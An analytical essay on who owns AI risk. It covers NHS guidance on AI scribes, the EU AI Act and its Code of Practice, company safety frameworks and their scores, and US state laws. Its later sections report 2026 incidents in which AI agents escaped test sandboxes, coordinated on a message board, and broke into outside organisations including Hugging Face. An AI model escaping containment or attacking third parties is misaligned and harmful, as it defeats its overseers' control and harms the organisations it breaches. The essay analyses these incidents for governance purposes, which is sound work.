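The consultancy McKinsey and the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, both surveyed companies about AI governance in 2025. Such surveys usually ask who is in charge, a useful question but one that a company can answer without having done anything. One respondent may name the chief executive because that person is in charge of everything, while a colleague would have named the head of technology. Neither answer shows that the person named has examined a particular system or could refuse to use it.

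In the English data, most of the systems had no safety case, even though the average organisation had the equivalent of one full-time safety officer. That level of staffing sounds adequate, and the researchers found the gap only because they also asked for records. Company surveys that ask only who oversees AI probably make ownership look more complete than it is.

Counting records can also mislead, because a copied template counts the same as months of careful work. TSB would have scored well on both measures, because its register named a risk owner, who signed a statement. In a more revealing survey, a researcher would pick one AI system at random in each company, ask to see its latest approval, and ask whoever signed it what could still go wrong and whether they could have refused.

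### AI scribes and NHS England's warning

NHS England published its first guidance on AI scribes in April 2025, while the health secretary was encouraging their use. In it, NHS England told organisations to assign a clinical safety officer and complete the DCB0160 documents, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025).

Six weeks later, on 9 June, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, wrote to warn that scribes which did not comply with the guidance were "still being widely used in clinical practice". The Medical Republic's *NHS drops ‘medical device’ bomb on AI scribes in UK* reported that some were free trials and that individual clinicians had obtained some directly. Price-Forbes told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that fell short, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders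 trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*.

The British Medical Association then advised GPs to pause their use of scribes unless they had done the safety and data protection checks, according to Digital Health's *BMA warns GPs on the ‘substantial’ risks of AI scribing tools* (2025). Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS’s digital blind spot*, write that the letter revealed how many clinicians did not know their legal obligations. Both worked on the compliance study and do commercial work in the field, but the spread of free trials supports their claim, since a doctor can start using a scribe in an afternoon without procurement staff knowing.

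The June 2025 notice required any scribe that produced summaries to be registered as a Class 1 medical device. Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), written for GPs' local representatives, still repeated the requirement in January. The rules changed on 29 July 2026, when the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published guidance under which some scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Scribes intended to support diagnosis or treatment are still medical devices.

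A hospital needs a DCB0160 assessment whether or not the scribe is a medical device. The assessment arguably matters more when it is not, because the manufacturer then has no medical-device duty to monitor the product in use or report serious incidents to the regulator. Hospitals can also consult a national register of scribe suppliers, which opened in January 2026, but suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. A hospital that treated the register as proof of safety would repeat the retailer's mistake of assuming that a supplier's tests covered its own use.

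### Supplier, hospital or clinician

| Party | Main tasks | Possible liability |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Complete the DCB0129 safety case and build in safeguards against misuse | Depends heavily on the contract; the hospital may sue to recover its losses |
| Hospital or GP practice | Complete the DCB0160 safety case, train staff and monitor errors | May owe the patient a duty of care that it cannot pass on, and may be liable by default if no other party clearly is or if the supplier lacks sufficient cover |
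| Clinician | Review, correct and approve each draft | May be liable for using a non-compliant scribe, according to the June 2025 notice |

NHS England has described liability with varying confidence. Its original guidance said that practices "may still be liable" for negligence claims, according to Pulse's *GP liability warning as health secretary pushes use of AI in NHS*. The June notice said that liability for non-compliant products "will be held by" the trust, the practice or individual clinicians. The current guidance calls the law "complex and largely uncharted", which is probably the most accurate description, because courts have decided few cases and an NHS England letter would not bind them. The June notice did not explain how to decide whether the trust or the clinician would be liable, which a doctor using a free trial would most want to know.

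Suppose the hospital's scribe does comply, and a tired doctor approves a note that wrongly records chest pain. The doctor helped cause the error and had a duty to check the draft. But the hospital's safety case relied on that check, and the hospital decided how many patients the doctor would see. If it left the doctor too little time to read the drafts, the doctor becomes a liability sink, like the retailer's supervisor.

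NHS England lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the risks of AI scribes. The Medical Republic reports a related worry that users will eventually stop reading the summaries. Before launch, a hospital could test this by putting known errors into drafts of simulated consultations and counting how many its doctors caught in the time they normally have. Whoever accepts the residual risk could then use that result instead of assuming that doctors will check.

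NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), the letter that accompanied the July change, tells boards to make sure there are "clear lines of accountability" for decisions based on a scribe's output. It also advises them to secure contractual rights to check performance and manage changes, including when the supplier updates its AI model. DCB0160 already requires hospitals to consider the risks of updates, but a hospital without those rights may not find out that the model has changed.

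## Risk owners in EU rules and AI companies' frameworks

The standards for English hospital software divide the safety work between the manufacturer and the hospital. The EU's AI Act similarly divides it between the provider, which develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Those rules depend heavily on what AI companies write down about how they manage risk.

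### The declaration of conformity

The Act is strictest about high-risk systems. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, gives AI in employment and healthcare as examples. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and keep the declaration for ten years. The provider assumes responsibility for the system's compliance by drawing up the declaration, which must include the signer's name and job title.

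That person signs for the company, though, and the company bears the responsibility. The signer could be a compliance manager with no power to delay the sale. The declaration also has no field for residual risk, because it certifies only that the system conforms. The provider has to manage residual risk and judge whether it is acceptable in a separate process, but the Act does not specify who in the company makes that judgement. Its quality management rules come closer to doing so, because they require a written accountability framework covering management and other staff. A provider could use that framework to name a risk owner for each system, or it could list only departments.

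Nobody has to sign a declaration under the AI Act yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys. The European Commission says it is preparing guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

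### Deployers and when they become providers

If the online retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants, it becomes the deployer and must follow the provider's instructions, use relevant input data, monitor the system's performance and keep its logs for at least six months. If the retailer has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. The retailer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

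The oversight rule gives junior employees some protection against becoming liability sinks. A recruiter who has 800 applications and no permission to depart from the system's ranking lacks the authority the Act requires. But the rule concerns the people who supervise the system day to day, so the retailer does not have to identify who chose to buy the system or who could withdraw it.

A deployer takes on the duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Changing the purpose is the easiest to do by accident. If the retailer's personnel staff paste CVs into a general chatbot and ask for a shortlist, the retailer has arguably become the provider of a recruitment system. It would then have to test and document a model whose workings it has never seen, and sign the declaration.

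The chatbot's maker would normally have to help by supplying information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The maker can do this with one sentence in its terms of use, which can leave the retailer alone with duties it has no practical way to perform.

### The Code of Practice on ownership

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission describes the Code of Practice as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that companies can use to show they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means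 that it complies with the Act.

The chapter concerns systemic risk, or risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among its examples. The chapter, republished by the campaign group Future of Life Institute as *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides responsibility for this risk into four parts.

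| Responsibility | Task | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A committee of the board, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risk and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or head of product. They pass narrower duties down to operational managers |
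| Support and monitoring | Help and check the owners, including by assessing risks | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Tell the board or independent body whether these arrangements are adequate | For example, a chief audit executive, with internal auditors and outside help where appropriate |

A company may divide the work differently if that suits its structure, but one that follows this pattern can presume it has met the requirement. Banks have long used a similar arrangement.

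Making the head of research an owner is sensible, because that person can change what researchers do and will be affected by a delay. The chapter addresses the conflict of interest by assigning the monitoring to somebody else. Uber's self-driving division lacked this separation because its head of operations was also its safety manager. OpenAI's decision to put research and safety under one executive would fit the Code only if another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, did the monitoring.

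The chapter is weaker on who has the final say. If the head of research wants to run a hacking test with the monitoring switched off and the chief risk officer objects, the chapter gives the chief risk officer no veto. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include being able to challenge decisions and not retaliating against staff who report risks to the authorities. But a challenge can fail, so the company has to settle in its own framework who decides. Several executives can also share ownership of a risk, which brings back the danger that each accepts a part of it and nobody weighs the whole.

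The chapter requires companies to give these people enough staff, money and computing power, and access to information. That access could have helped OpenAI's incident leaders in July, when they did not know about the message board their colleagues had seen.

### What the model report records

Companies that sign the Code agree to decide in advance how they will judge whether a systemic risk is acceptable. For the main dangers, they must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures. They may continue developing, selling or using the model only if they judge the risk acceptable.

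They must then explain the judgement in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must contain:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- a description of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision

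The conditions serve the same purpose as the triggers in a US authorisation to operate. A company must update the report if one of them occurs, if the model's abilities change materially, or after a serious incident or near miss. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update every six months even if none of these things happens.

The report has to describe how the company reached its decision, but it does not have to name who made it. A sentence like "The leadership reviewed the results and approved the launch" might satisfy the wording, although the AI Office could ask for more. An investigator would learn little from that sentence about whether one executive had weighed the whole risk, or whether the executive responsible for monitoring had objected. Companies send the full text to the AI Office but only have to publish summaries, so the public will usually learn even less.

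The report is due when a model goes on the market, give or take a few weeks. OpenAI's research prototype was never intended for the market, so it would not have required one. The chapter does call for lighter checks at set points throughout development, and a report on a released model must describe how the company has used that model internally. But a company could train a dangerous prototype, test it and delete it without ever explaining to the AI Office in writing why it considered the risk acceptable.

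An accident could still require a report, which a company must file within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The report must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. Because the analysis centres on what the model did and why, a company could complete it without identifying who approved the activity. The chapter also has companies keep track of relevant information before an incident, because it "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they notice one. OpenAI lost evidence this way when it rebuilt its server and erased the agents' message board.

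### What five companies have written

AI companies set out their rules in documents that they call safety frameworks or scaling policies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that draws mainly on the Code and has a section on responsibility for risk. The fullest comparison of companies' own documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Companies revise these documents often. The comparison covers the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

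| Company | Who decides or owns the risk | Who advises or checks | What the framework names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff and outsiders may comment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the decision before launch | A post |
| Google DeepMind | Has rules for launch decisions, but defines ownership poorly | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework | Unspecified bodies |
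| Microsoft | Senior executives designated by the company | Internal auditors, under the company's general rules | Posts |
| Meta | A leadership team | Outside experts "where relevant" | A group |
| xAI | Vague on both | Possibly outside reviewers | Few details |

Microsoft comes closest to designating risk owners, because it delegates authority over risk to particular executives. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but does not clearly define that person's duties. Anthropic is the only one of the five with a post created for this purpose, the Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer approves decisions to train or deploy models covered by the policy and makes sure the work has enough resources.

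Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's officer is meant to make decisions or challenge them. This matters because an officer who shares a decision with the chief executive is poorly placed to criticise it. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A senior scientist fits the Code's description of a risk owner better than its description of an independent monitor.

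It is harder to establish who can block a launch. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. xAI, for instance, writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risk is material and unjustifiable. An employee who saw such a risk could not tell from that sentence whom to contact or whether that person could act on it.

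A company can name a risk owner and still leave that person discretion, as in "The head of research may pause training if the results look worrying." There is a case for some discretion because nobody can list every danger in advance, and a rigid rule written for last year's models may force a pointless shutdown or miss a new problem.

### How the frameworks scored on ownership and decisions

The SaferAI study covered 12 companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each. One researcher scored the governance criteria, a second scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the results. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 per cent. The median was 18 per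 cent.

Governance, which covers decisions, audit, oversight and culture, counted for a quarter of the total. Some of its parts directly concern who is accountable for a model.

| Company | Risk ownership | Rules for launch decisions | Escalation procedures | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 75% | 50% | 49% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 10% or less | 25% |
| xAI | 25% | 10% | 50% | 16% |
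| Meta | 25% or less | 75% | 10% or less | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% or less | 50% or more | 10% or less | 12% |

Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 per cent for their rules on launch decisions, but nine scored 25 per cent or less on risk ownership. Writing a procedure is easier than making someone answerable for its result. A company can state that a model must pass its tests before launch, and that leaders will review the results, without saying which leader accepts the remaining risk.

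Other checks were rarer still. Eight companies had no executive risk officer, and seven did not mention internal audit. Only G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had a proper management committee for risk. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to give G42's high marks less weight than other companies' marks.

Accepting a risk also requires some idea of how much risk is too much, and every company scored below 25 per cent on this measure. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and it doesn't give a probability either. Under the US military's matrix, severity alone would not determine who has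 to sign off on the risk.

The companies are not entirely to blame for this gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists risk evaluation, which includes deciding whether to accept a risk, among the stages with unsolved problems, partly because there is little stable scientific consensus. But companies can name a risk owner without scientific consensus. A company that adopted the best governance rule any of its competitors had written on each point would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent.

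The study acknowledges that it scored documents and checked whether rules existed, not whether they worked. A company with good practices but little documentation would therefore score badly, while one that ignored its own promises could score well. The study also describes its standard as aspirational, so the low totals are less damning than they look, though this does not affect the differences between companies.

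OpenAI's case is a useful check on what these scores can predict. The study gave the company 90 per cent each for its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee, and ranked it second overall. Neither body appears in OpenAI's account of the decisions to run and restart the July tests. The framework described a careful process for launches, but the agents broke out during a test that was not part of a launch.

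### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is clearer than the EU rules about internal use. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively internally. A short internal test may not count as extensive use.

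SB 53 also requires companies to describe the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow the framework. It does not require a named risk owner, so a company could comply by naming an officer or by describing a committee or a reporting line. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as violating one's own framework. Because vague commitments are harder to violate, the penalty may give lawyers a reason to prefer wording such as "as appropriate".

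New York's legislature took a more direct approach in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to base it largely on California's text, which requires governance practices rather than named people. Even the June version would not have created a risk owner, because a compliance officer is responsible for whether the company followed its protocol, and the protocol may permit a launch that turns out badly.

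### Whether the AI Act covers testing

California's law mentions internal use. The EU's AI Act does not expressly mention it, and two exemptions make it uncertain whether the Act covers it. One exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The other exempts research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

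Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, reads the exemptions literally. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," he told Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks lawmakers never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. This is a natural reading for OpenAI's research prototype.

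Apollo Research, which studies the safety of AI models, reads the Act more broadly. It argues that internal use brings a model under the Act unless the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research, though it accepts that the question is open. On this view, the Act would cover a model that writes a company's software every day, but it might not cover a hacking test, because OpenAI could call the test research.

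The Act's wording is another argument against a complete exemption. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. This requirement would be odd if development were always outside the law. A defender of the exemption could reply that the duty covers only models that a company eventually sells, so a provider must review how its product was developed but has no such duty for a prototype it abandons.

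That reply does not help much with GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that ran a few of the agents in the break-in. If it was already on sale in the EU during the tests, they were not pre-release tests, and OpenAI already had a provider's duties for it. OpenAI might answer that it was testing a different version, with safeguards removed. The Commission would still have a stronger case over the commercial model than over the prototype.

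An unnamed European Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the AI Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The comparison helps explain why Europeans should have a say in a test run in California, but it leaves unclear when the duty begins. People judge a laboratory that leaks a virus by the precautions it took before the leak. If the Act applied only from the moment of escape, OpenAI would have had no duty under it to check the sandbox beforehand, and it is hard to see how the company would have breached the Act. The Act would also treat two equally careless companies differently if only one company's model escaped.

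### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has been looking at two incidents from the summer of 2026: the attack on Hugging Face, and the case of an Anthropic model that reached the internet during testing and broke into three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

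Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said the requests deal with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Security includes whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The European Commission says a panel of independent scientific advisers held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies had lost control of models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the panel's members worried that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate safety and security practices, and that many incidents might go unreported.

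Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission has not confirmed this. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory is better than the one about escape because it concerns what the companies did beforehand, and would apply equally to a careless test that ended well. It also conflicts with the research exemption, so the companies will probably contest it.

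They may also have an argument based on timing, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, although the duties themselves had applied since August 2025.

The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. For a company with sales of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, far more than California could collect for a single violation of SB 53. But the Act has no equivalent of the British rule that let a regulator pursue TSB's technology chief, so nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic risks a personal penalty under it.

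An investigation could still identify the people involved. The Code requires a company to describe in its framework how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk, and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Investigators could check OpenAI's copy to see who was supposed to own the risk of the July tests, and then question that person.
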